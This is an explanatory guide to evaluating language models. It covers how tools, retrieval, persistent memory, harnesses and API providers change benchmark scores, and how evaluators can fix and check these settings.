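# Controlling for Tool Access, Retrieval and Memory in Evaluations of Language Models

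## Models, tools, retrieval and memory

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. An evaluation gives a model questions or tasks and scores the replies, so that developers, buyers and regulators can compare models. This was fairly simple when models only continued a prompt. Most current products connect the model to other software, such as a search engine, a place to run code or a store of notes about the user. The score then reflects the model and this software together, and two companies may have combined them quite differently.

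The harness is the program around the model that passes it prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool is any operation that the harness offers to the model, from a calculator to a web browser. Retrieval means fetching text from the web, a document collection or a database and placing it in the model's input. Persistent memory is information that the system keeps outside the weights and supplies in later tasks or sessions. Changing any of these can change the answer even when the weights stay the same. Search can supply last week's election result, a calculator can prevent an arithmetic error, and a cap on the number of searches can stop the model before it finds the page it needs.

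A test therefore measures a configuration, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, retrieval, memory and limits. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent, a model that works through a task over many tool calls, means evaluating the harness and the model together.

### One tool call, step by step

A model cannot open a web page. Anthropic's *How tool use works* is blunt about this: "The model never runs anything on its own." It writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries the request out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the models behind ChatGPT, follows a question about the weather in Paris through the whole loop:

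1. The harness sends the model the question and a description of a tool. The description gives the tool's name (get_weather), its purpose and the argument it needs, a location.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request that names get_weather and gives Paris as the location.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the weather lookup, which returns 25 degrees Celsius.
4. The harness sends the model everything so far: the tool description, the question, the call and the result.
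5. The model writes its answer, that it is 25 degrees in Paris today, or makes another call, and the harness goes round again.

Two configurations can differ at each of these steps. The tool description is text in the prompt, and OpenAI counts it against the model's context limit, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Offering a tool therefore changes the input even if the model never calls it. The extra text may also hurt performance, since models can lose some precision in finding information as the context grows, according to Anthropic. As a rough guide, OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

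Training affects how reliably a model calls a tool. Anthropic publishes standard descriptions for a few common tools, including a command shell and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. If an evaluator gives every model the same custom shell, some models may still have been trained on more similar tools than others.

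Who runs the tool also matters. Anthropic's servers run the web search loop, and one request may trigger several searches before the evaluator receives a reply. If the loop reaches its limit, the evaluator's harness receives a paused response, which it must send back for the model to continue. A harness that treated the pause as a final answer would mark unfinished work as wrong.

### Where an answer can come from

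*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways a model can answer a factual question. When asked where Thierry de Sienne was born, a model that has memorised the fact replies that he was born in Germany. A model with a database first writes a query for his birthplace, receives "Germany", and then gives the same reply word for word, so someone who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model memorised the fact or looked it up.

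The two routes have different limits. A model with *P* parameters (its weights) of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings, and it needs a separate setting for every set of facts it might have to store. From this Houliston and colleagues derive a minimum size for a model that must memorise arbitrary facts:

*P* ≥ (|*N*| / *b*) × Σₐ log₂|*V*ₐ|

Here |*N*| is the number of people in the database and |*V*ₐ| is the number of possible values for an attribute such as birthplace. The minimum doubles when the number of people doubles. The supporting experiments used very small models and synthetic biographies. To reach 95% recall, models that memorised facts needed roughly eight more parameters for each extra fact, while the requirement for models with a lookup tool levelled off after about 1,000 facts. Below that point, the tool-trained models had memorised their particular databases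 and did badly on new ones, so having a lookup tool did not guarantee that a model had learned to look things up.

A model gets all information outside its weights through its context window, the text available to it when it generates a response. This includes the instructions, the question, the conversation so far and any tool results. Retrieved text is the part that comes from a search or database query. An evaluator who types a passage into the prompt knows exactly what each model received. With retrieval, the passage depends on the query the model wrote and what the search engine returned that day.

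On long tasks, an agent may also write notes, such as a list of files it has already checked, and read them back once the original text has dropped out of the context. Notes that the harness deletes when the task ends affect only that task, but notes it keeps become persistent memory and can cause carry-over, an effect of an earlier task or session on a later one. Persistent memory may also change when no test is running. For example, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memories.

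OpenAI's *Dreaming*, on the memory system in ChatGPT, shows how much a few stored facts can change an answer. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and lights and recommends a particular trigger. Memory can also affect retrieval, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to write its search queries, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. ChatGPT may therefore write different queries for the same question on two accounts with the same search tool.

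### From closed-book tests to products that search

Researchers were separating stored knowledge from looked-up text before language models had tools in the present sense. Reading comprehension, the most popular kind of question answering, gave the system a passage containing the answer along with the question. Open-domain question answering was harder because the system had to find the passage in a collection such as Wikipedia. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) removed both the passage and the collection. They trained Google's T5 models further on example questions, then tested them on questions alone, a task they called closed-book question answering. Their best model scored 42.8 on WebQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, while the best open-book system, which could search for text, scored 42.4.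 On Natural Questions, another such set, their model scored 35.2 and the best open-book system scored 41.5.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, divided their results table into closed-book and open-book rows. Their system, RAG, combined a text generator of 400 million parameters with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and scored 44.5 on Natural Questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, used a stricter closed-book rule that also forbade further training on the question set. With some solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 still scored 71.2% on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, compared with 68.0% for RAG. *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (2022) tested models with no evidence, with evidence from a Google search,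 and with the passages that the datasets supplied.

In all this work, language models were closed-book by default, and researchers had to add access to outside information. Consumer products reversed that default. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) announced that ChatGPT would decide from the question whether to search the web, and by February 2025 anyone could use the feature without an account. ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, and a year later it began to draw on past conversations as well. BGR, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that both forms of memory were on by default outside Europe. In August 2025 Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that Gemini would also use past chats by default, with the stated aim that it should not answer a user's prompt as it would answer anyone else's. That is a reasonable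 aim for an assistant, but it complicates evaluation, because the same prompt is supposed to be the same test for everyone. Evaluators who want closed-book conditions in these products now have to turn off search and memory.

Newer benchmarks keep the old division and add to it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separately tests recall from the model's weights, use of a search tool and faithfulness to a supplied document. The three tests use different questions, so subtracting a model's recall score from its search score does not measure how much search helps.

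### Factors, confounds and controls

In an experiment, a factor is something the experimenter varies on purpose, such as whether search is on. A confound is something else that varies along with the factor and could also explain the result. A control condition is a comparison run that matches the main one in everything except the factor.

GPT-3 outperformed RAG, but this result does not show whether retrieval helps, because the two systems also differed in size and training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, hundreds of times as many as RAG's generator, and unlike RAG it had not trained on the question set. A controlled comparison would have tested GPT-3 with and without the same Wikipedia index, or done the same with RAG's generator.

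The harness and the grading can also introduce confounds. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra, in which a newer model appeared to have improved at a task involving database queries. The model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a bug in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared once Buleandra fixed the bug. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 of their closed-book model's answers that had been graded as wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. The rest were worded differently from the answer key, were correct but missing from the key, or responded to questions that couldn't be answered without more context. The automatic grader checked for phrases copied from a document, so it probably penalised open-book systems less.

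The no-tool baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) criticised studies that changed the method and the tool together, and studies whose only no-tool baseline was the tool-using prompt with the tool disabled, so that the model had to make up the tool's output. The best way to solve a problem without tools may be very different from the best way to solve it with them. When Jacovi and colleagues compared such a baseline with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, each did better about as often as the other, so an evaluator who tried only one could easily have overstated what the tool added.

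One practical defence is to test systems under a regime, a named set of tool, retrieval and memory settings fixed in advance. In a tool-closed regime, the model cannot call tools or retrieve outside text. In a tool-open regime, the model has access to listed tools, whether or not it calls them. The search test of Cheng and colleagues is tool-open, and it gives every model the same search engine, Brave, with the same description.

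### One question under four configurations

In an invented example, the same model is asked under four configurations what year the Morvay ferry made its last crossing, and it correctly answers 1987 each time.

With no tools and an empty memory, the model either recalled the year from its weights or guessed it. One lucky guess is quite possible when the answer is a year. Over several hundred questions, luck averages out and the score becomes decent evidence of stored knowledge, though not of the model's ability to search.

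A correct answer with web search on shows that this configuration can supply the fact, but not how it did so. The model may have found an article about the ferry, answered from its weights without searching, or landed on a page that lists the test's answers. A log of the searches helps but does not settle where the answer came from. Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time on Natural Questions. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) also cites earlier work in which models with retrieval ignored the retrieved text and relied on their weights.

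With search off, the system could still answer correctly from a single note in memory, saved last week when the user mentioned that the ferry closed in 1987. In a test of memory, a correct answer is evidence that the system stored the note, supplied it at the right moment and used it. In a test of general knowledge, the same answer is no evidence that the model knew the date, and counting it would be unfair to a rival whose memory was empty. A stored note can also do harm. OpenAI's *Dreaming* includes the example of a model that recommends takeaway food in Singapore to a user who has already gone home.

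Finally, the evaluator clears the memory and includes a newspaper paragraph about the last crossing in the prompt. A correct answer is now mainly evidence of reading, and the strength of that evidence depends on the paragraph. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small open models, found them more accurate with the passages supplied with a question set, which it likens to an answer booklet, than with passages from their own training data that also contained the answer, which it likens to a textbook. The model may still have recalled the year from training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by training models on anonymised text. One such model, with three billion parameters, answered 3.8% of questions correctly on a closed-book test of facts, against 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. If a model like that answers 1987 after reading the paragraph, it almost certainly got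 the year from the paragraph.

Mixed results would have been more useful than four correct answers. Suppose the model fails with no tools, fails again with search on, and succeeds once the paragraph is in the prompt. The model can evidently find the answer in the paragraph when it has it, so the problem is in the search. Either the model made no search call, it wrote a poor query, or the engine returned nothing useful.

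## Choosing which configurations to compare

An evaluator could get a usable score by asking the ferry question under any of the four configurations, and which score to report depends on the claim it has to support.

### Matching the regime to the claim

A claim about what a model knows, or can work out unaided, needs tool-closed runs, because a search could supply the answer.

A claim about a product should be based on tests that use the settings customers get, including those that lower the score. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic, but Fable 5's production safeguards pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, Opus 4.8 finished the task after a safety refusal. A company deciding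 whether to buy Fable 5 should use the 84.3% figure, even though Opus 4.8 contributed to it. *DeepLearning.AI*'s article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside tests, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused prompts, and dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures.

An evaluation meant to show the most a model can do needs to give it the best tools anyone has found for it. In BenchCAD, for instance, a model writes code to reproduce a three-dimensional object from pictures, and a perfect match scores 1. On 1,000 of its files, Anthropic measured 0.379 for Mythos 5 without tools and 0.650 when the model could run Python to render its attempt and check it. Testing only without tools would have badly underestimated the model. Letting it start helper agents can raise the score further. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure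 facts on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% with helpers. Even 93.3% is a lower bound on what the model can do, since an untried harness might do better.

### Regime gain, like-for-like difference and interaction

Let *S*(*m*, *r*) be the score of model *m* under regime *r*. With two models, A and B, and two regimes, tool-closed and tool-open, there are four scores, and three quantities describe how they relate:

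- Regime gain: *G*(*m*) = *S*(*m*, open) − *S*(*m*, closed)
- Like-for-like difference: *D*(*r*) = *S*(A, *r*) − *S*(B, *r*)
- Interaction: *I* = *D*(open) − *D*(closed) = *G*(A) − *G*(B)

The regime gain is the change in one model's score on the same questions when its tools change. The like-for-like difference is the gap between two models' scores when both have the same tools. The two expressions for the interaction are equal because they rearrange the same four scores. If the interaction is zero, the tools help both models by the same amount, and the gap between the models is the same in either regime. If it is large, the gap depends on the regime, and the models' ranking may even reverse.

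### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, some with images. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists it as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. But developers have published scores for it in both regimes, which makes it convenient for working through the formulas. The scores below, in percent, come from system cards, the technical reports Anthropic publishes with its models.

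| | No tools | With tools | Regime gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Like-for-like difference | 9.2 | 6.6 | −2.6 (interaction) |

The settings match closely. For the runs with tools, Anthropic gave both models web search, page fetching, code execution and programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes code that calls its tools. Both had a limit of one million tokens and the same grader, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 repeats the two Opus 4.8 scores. Each card has its own blocklist of pages about the exam, so the models may have had slightly different pages available to search.

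Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 9.2 points when neither model has tools and by 6.6 when both do. Someone who takes one score from each model's announcement without checking whether tools were used could find a lead as small as 1.1 points or as large as 14.7 for the same two models. Mythos 5 without tools beats Opus 4.8 with tools by only 1.1 points, because tools raise Opus 4.8's score by 8.1 (9.2 − 8.1). Mythos 5 with tools beats Opus 4.8 without them by 14.7, because tools raise Mythos 5's score by 5.5 (9.2 + 5.5).

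The interaction of −2.6 means that the tools added 2.6 points more to Opus 4.8's score than to Mythos 5's. This does not necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 uses tools better, because Mythos 5 had fewer wrong answers left to correct, which is a normalisation problem. The gains are for all four tools together, so they do not show how much search contributed.

Published tables often put scores from different configurations under one heading. In the Mythos 5 card, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 44.4 to 41.4 without tools but trails it by 51.4 to 52.2 with them. Anthropic took these figures from the other developers' published results, so "with tools" may mean OpenAI's tools in one row and Google's in the next. If so, the 0.8-point gap is not a like-for-like difference.

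The same thing can happen between two models from one company. The card lists an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 64.7 with tools, slightly above Mythos 5's 64.5. According to a web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises the earlier test, the 64.7 comes from runs of up to three million tokens in which the harness periodically condensed the context. Mythos 5 had a third of that budget and no condensing. If the summary is right, these two scores don't show that the older model is as good with tools as Mythos 5.

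### One common harness or each model's own

An evaluator comparing models from different companies can run them all in the same harness or run each in the harness that suits it best, usually assumed to be the one its developer sells. A shared harness may handicap a model that learned to work with different tools. Separate harnesses avoid this, but the result then compares the companies' engineering as well as their models.

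Earlier research mostly did neither consistently. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked at how others had tested agents on nine benchmarks. They found only two where anyone had run four or more of the models on their list with the same scaffold (another word for harness). They then did the work themselves, with 21,730 runs of nine models at a cost of about $40,000.

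Their results give some support to both views. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, they tried Browser-Use, a harness that automates a browser, and SeeAct, one that works from screenshots. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so choosing either as the standard would have favoured one company. Harnesses built for the task also beat a single general-purpose harness used for several benchmarks. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs.

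The best argument for a common harness is that tuning has no natural stopping point. Epoch AI, a research group, warns in its newsletter that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test itself and makes models hard to compare directly. It recommends comparing models with a standard harness, such as the deliberately simple coding harness mini-SWE-agent, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what is currently possible.

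A common harness does not necessarily lower a model's score. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in mini-SWE-agent, on the same cloud setup as its own models, and measured 37.5% on the 74 tasks of FrontierBench. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, had measured 34.4% with OpenAI's own Codex harness. The two testers used different machines, so the three-point difference means little, but there is no sign that the unfamiliar harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

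Other models' scores have fallen sharply. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, paired five models with four harnesses and added two developers' own pairings of model and harness. The table gives the paper's scores, in percent, for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude minus GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | +7.9 |
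| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | −30.2 |
| Developer's own (Claude Code, Codex) | 49.2 | 55.6 | −6.3 |

Each of the first four rows is a fair comparison in a common harness, but which model scores higher depends on the harness. The gap between the models shifts by 38.1 points between OpenHands and PI. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks out of 63, with one scored run of each model, so it could be luck. Its 19-task deficit in PI is much harder to explain that way. Testing each model in its developer's harness doesn't settle which is better, since neither did best there. If each model is run in its best harness from the table, GPT-6 Astra leads by 3.2 points, or two tasks.

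Li and colleagues read the logs to find out why the harness mattered so much. PI's command shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs across two benchmarks got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, which protected it. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats a failing action, and this ended 55 runs. In 48 of those, Kimi K3 was repeating an edit request with a required part missing. On one such task, Kimi K3 had a design that passed in two other harnesses, but OpenHands stopped the run before it had written any code, so its score of zero there is very weak evidence of how well it programs.

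With a grid this size there is no single interaction figure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, calculate a residual for each pairing of model *m* and harness *h*:

residual(*m*, *h*) = score(*m*, *h*) − average for *m* − average for *h* + overall average

They apply it to the share of runs that finish properly, but it also works for accuracy. A positive residual means that the pair did better than the model's and the harness's averages would predict. In a two-by-two grid, each residual (0.65 points in the exam example) is a quarter the size of the interaction, so the two are not interchangeable. Residuals also depend on which models are in the grid. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven harnesses, removing another model from the analysis cut GLM-5.3-Flash's residual in the Goose harness from 4.62 points to 1.92.

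Some experiments find no reversals. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in Claude Code, in their developers' harnesses and in the open-source OpenCode. Each model's best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, while average scores changed by up to 0.055, so the harness mainly affected how reliably a model reached its best. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long multilingual office tasks, the harness affected some models much more than others. Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code but 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1 varied by at most 0.009 across harnesses. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a particular model's score will be stable across harnesses.

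Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models have similar ability. They point to SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. Models of similar ability will naturally have similar scores, and including a weaker model would have widened the spread. The example is still a good reason not to take a two-point lead across different harnesses seriously.

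### The API provider

Several providers may host the same open model, and two evaluators with the same harness can get different scores if they send requests to different providers' APIs. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up an agent test. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. But Epoch AI names providers' bugs and instabilities as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models.

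To measure how much the provider affects scores, Epoch AI sent the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond to several open models through different providers, keeping everything else constant. Every model's score varied with the provider. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. One provider never received the setting that controls how long the model reasons, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it does not normally do for its published scores. A tester who kept retrying would see smaller differences between providers.

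The request format also matters. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own API implementation and the widely used OpenAI-compatible format. That is larger than most gaps between competing models. Li and colleagues handled this problem sensibly by sending every request to the model's own developer and switching off automatic rerouting to other hosts.

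### When to run both

Testing two models, each in a common harness and in its own, takes four configurations instead of two. The cost depends heavily on which model is paired with which harness. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower. Claude Opus 5 in PI cost $20.28. One pass through the 63 tasks would therefore cost about $290 for the cheapest pairing and $1,280 for the most expensive. Most organisations can afford that, but some benchmarks cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of their Online Mind2Web tests because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000.

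A second harness often isn't worth running. A buyer choosing between two finished products only needs to test them as sold, and a company that has already built its own harness should test candidate models in it. The surrounding software is also less likely to affect results on short questions answered without tools. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the error expected from so few questions.

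Comparing models both in a common harness and with each in its own is worthwhile when the tasks are long, the models are close and the evaluator wants to claim that one model is better in general. Harness changes have moved scores by ten points or more on several coding benchmarks, so a smaller lead in one harness could easily disappear in another. If the same model leads in both comparisons, the claim is much safer. If the order changes, the evaluator should drop the claim and publish both results rather than their average, which would describe a configuration that nobody uses.

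Evaluators looking for each model's best harness should choose it on one set of tasks and report the score on another. The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, and a model tested in more harnesses has more chances to be lucky. *Harness-Bench* separates the two steps in this way, and in all 20 repetitions, models completed a larger share of tasks in full when the harness was chosen for each model separately than when one was chosen for all of them. Some of the fit between a model and its harness therefore carries over to new tasks, so evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have good reason to look for its best harness.

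## Checking which tools and memory are switched on

A run labelled "no tools" is tool-closed only if nothing in the harness, the provider's API or the network can supply outside text. Defaults vary widely between products, so evaluators need to check the actual settings before scoring.

### The settings list

For each configuration, the evaluator records nine settings:

| Setting | What to record |
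|---|---|
| Model version | The full identifier, and any other model that may answer some requests |
| Access route | Consumer app (with plan and region) or API (with host and endpoint) |
| System prompt | The evaluator's own text, and whether the provider adds more |
| Tools | Each tool by name and version, including any that the provider adds |
| Network access | Which machines in the test can reach which addresses |
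| Retrieval source | Live web, cached pages or a particular document collection |
| Memory store | What it contains at the start, and whether a run can add to it |
| Conversation state on the server | Any earlier turns that the provider puts into the input |
| Limits | Maximum tool calls, tokens and time |

The access route comes early in the list because it affects most of the other entries. The same model may have search and memory in a company's app but neither in its API, and it may refuse different requests in each. Some entries will be impossible to complete and should be recorded as "unknown". For example, outsiders usually can't read a system prompt that the provider adds.

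### Search in the APIs

An evaluator can find out most of what is switched on in an API from its documentation. In Anthropic's Messages API, the basic interface to Claude, the model can search the web only if the request lists the search tool, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents, search is on by default, so an evaluator who doesn't want it has to change the agent's toolset. According to OpenAI's web search guide, the Responses API also needs the tool in the request, but the search model in the older Chat Completions API retrieves web pages before every answer. With Google's Gemini models, the evaluator turns on Google Search by listing it as a tool.

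| Interface | Web search by default | How to keep it off | Where a search appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Messages API | Off | Leave `web_search` out of `tools` | `server_tool_use` block, `web_search_requests` count |
| OpenAI Responses API | Off | Leave `web_search` out of `tools` | `web_search_call` item |
| OpenAI Chat Completions with gpt-5-search-api | Always on | Use another model | Cited links in `annotations` |
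| Google Interactions API | Off | Leave `google_search` out of `tools` | `steps` |

Listing one tool in an API request can switch on another. Since its February 2026 version, Anthropic's search tool has by default let Claude write code to filter the search results, and the API sets up code execution automatically. An evaluator who means to test Claude with search alone will therefore also be giving it code execution, unless they set `allowed_callers` to `direct`.

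OpenAI's web search tool fetches live pages unless the evaluator sets `external_web_access` to false, which restricts it to cached and indexed results. The older `web_search_preview` tool accepts the same setting but ignores it and still fetches live pages.

The harness should save the whole response, because the answer text may not show that a search took place. In Google's Interactions API, `output_text` holds only the last block of text and `steps` holds the tool calls, according to Google's overview of the API. For Google Cloud, Google's *GroundingMetadata* lists separate fields for Google Search queries (`webSearchQueries`) and queries to a private document collection (`retrievalQueries`), so a script that checks only `webSearchQueries` would miss the private searches. In Claude's responses, an identifier beginning `srvtoolu_` marks a call that ran on Anthropic's servers, according to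 Anthropic's *Server tools*. Anthropic also has an option that removes some of these records from the response when Claude searches from inside code. It is off by default, and evaluators should leave it off.

OpenAI returns some details only on request. Its reference page *Create a model response* lists the options, which include the full set of web sources, the passages that a file search found and the output of any code. The full set of web sources is useful because the model often consults more pages than it cites.

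### Conversation state on the server

An API can also carry material from one test question to the next. OpenAI lets developers attach a request to a stored conversation. The server puts the conversation's contents before the new question, then adds that question and the model's answer to the conversation. If a harness reuses one conversation for a whole benchmark, the model receives question 50 preceded by the previous 49 questions and its answers to them.

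OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but a saved response enters a later request only if the developer refers to it or to its conversation. Setting `store` to false prevents saving, and OpenAI always treats the setting as false for customers with its Zero Data Retention arrangement. Google also stores interactions by default, for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier.

Google's version can cause the opposite problem. A request that continues an earlier interaction inherits the earlier inputs and outputs but not the tools or the system instruction, so a harness that sets these only on the first turn will run the rest of the task without them.

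### Memory and search in consumer apps

Apps have more settings, and companies move them. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved facts, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Users can turn memory off in the personalisation settings. OpenAI warns that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. It also says that even with memory off, ChatGPT still makes limited use of past context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. An evaluator testing how ChatGPT responds to a dangerous request may therefore be unable to get a completely fresh start on an account with a history.

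A temporary chat in ChatGPT may not switch memory off. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, an article for the technology site Notebookcheck, reported in late August that these chats could now use saved memories. To prevent this, the user has to select "Unpersonalized" before the first message. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, that option removes memory, custom instructions and plugins. Comparing a normal chat with an unpersonalised one therefore doesn't isolate the effect of memory if the normal chat had plugins.

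Claude's app can save facts as the user chats and search old conversations. These are separate features, both on by default for individual subscribers, and the searches appear on screen as tool calls. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a switch for each in the settings, plus one that turns memory off for a single chat, which the user has to choose before the first message. In that chat, Claude doesn't use stored memories, search past chats or save anything to memory. For company accounts, memory starts on for each member in most organisations created since 31 October 2026, while in older ones each member has to turn it on.

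The single-chat switch is probably a better control than Claude's incognito mode. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude can't run code or create files in incognito chats in the new version of the app. An evaluator who used incognito to avoid memory would therefore also remove those two tools. A separate switch controls both web search and page fetching. When Claude searches, the app shows an indicator and the answer has citations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search*.

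Sometimes a web app reveals more than the API does. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that the ChatGPT website kept a log in the user's browser with the exact search queries, the pages retrieved and the pages cited. The API didn't give full access to these details at the time. The study treats the log as a privacy vulnerability, so it may not remain available.

### Probes for hidden tools and memory

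Documentation lists only the tools a provider discloses. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a commercial service may make several function calls for one request and return only the final output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives a method for estimating how many hidden reasoning tokens a model used from the prompt and its answer. This estimate helps to check a bill but doesn't identify which tools, if any, were used.

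Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*. They rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH benchmark as short programs that generate new versions with different numbers. GPT-4 solved 25.98% of the benchmark's original problems, but only 10.82% when it had to solve the original and three new versions of each, a relative drop of 58.35%. This was the smallest drop of any model in the study. The paper lists tool use among the threats to its results, because the researchers couldn't tell whether closed models had a calculator or something similar behind the API. They expected tools to make the drop smaller, so GPT-4's advantage over open models could have come partly from a tool, and the scores can't rule that out.

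An evaluator can test for a hidden feature by setting a task that the system could hardly complete without it. A pass can be close to proof that the feature exists, but a failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a system with the feature passes with probability *q*, and a system without it passes by luck with probability ε. A pass multiplies the odds that the feature exists by *q*/ε, which is 50,000 if *q* is 5% and ε is one in a million. A failure multiplies the odds by (1 − *q*)/(1 − ε), or about 0.95, so even 20 independent failures only reduce them to 36% of their starting value. The evaluator doesn't know *q*, and it may be tiny if the model rarely calls the tool, which would make a failure even weaker evidence.

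The simplest way to check for hidden search is to ask about something that happened after the model's training data ends. The answer should be hard to guess, such as yesterday's closing value of a stock index to two decimal places. A correct answer shows that recent information reached the system, but not how. The model may have searched, the provider may have put news into the system prompt, or the training data may be newer than advertised. A wrong or missing answer doesn't rule out a working search tool, because the model may not have called it or the search index may be a few days old.

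An evaluator can get more specific evidence by publishing a web page at a long random address, putting a random string on it, and asking the system what the page contains. If the web server logs a visit just after the question, something fetched the page. If the reply also contains the string, the page's text reached the model. A visit without the string is weaker evidence, since an automatic link scanner could have made it. A second page, whose address the evaluator shares with no one, helps identify stray crawlers. Search may still be on if there is no visit, because the tool may read only cached pages, as OpenAI's does with live access off, or may be unable to open an address directly.

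The equivalent probe for memory is to plant a random phrase in one session and ask for it in another. Four words picked at random from a list of 2,000 give 16 trillion combinations, so a correct reply almost certainly isn't luck. It shows that information carried over, but the phrase could have come from saved memory, a search of old chats or conversation state on the server. Failure to recall the phrase is particularly weak evidence that memory is off. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT doesn't keep every detail or check its history for every response, and a meaningless phrase is likely to be left out. A random name for a pet, mentioned in passing, is more like the facts these systems try to keep. The evaluator should use a spare account, because in both ChatGPT and Claude a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

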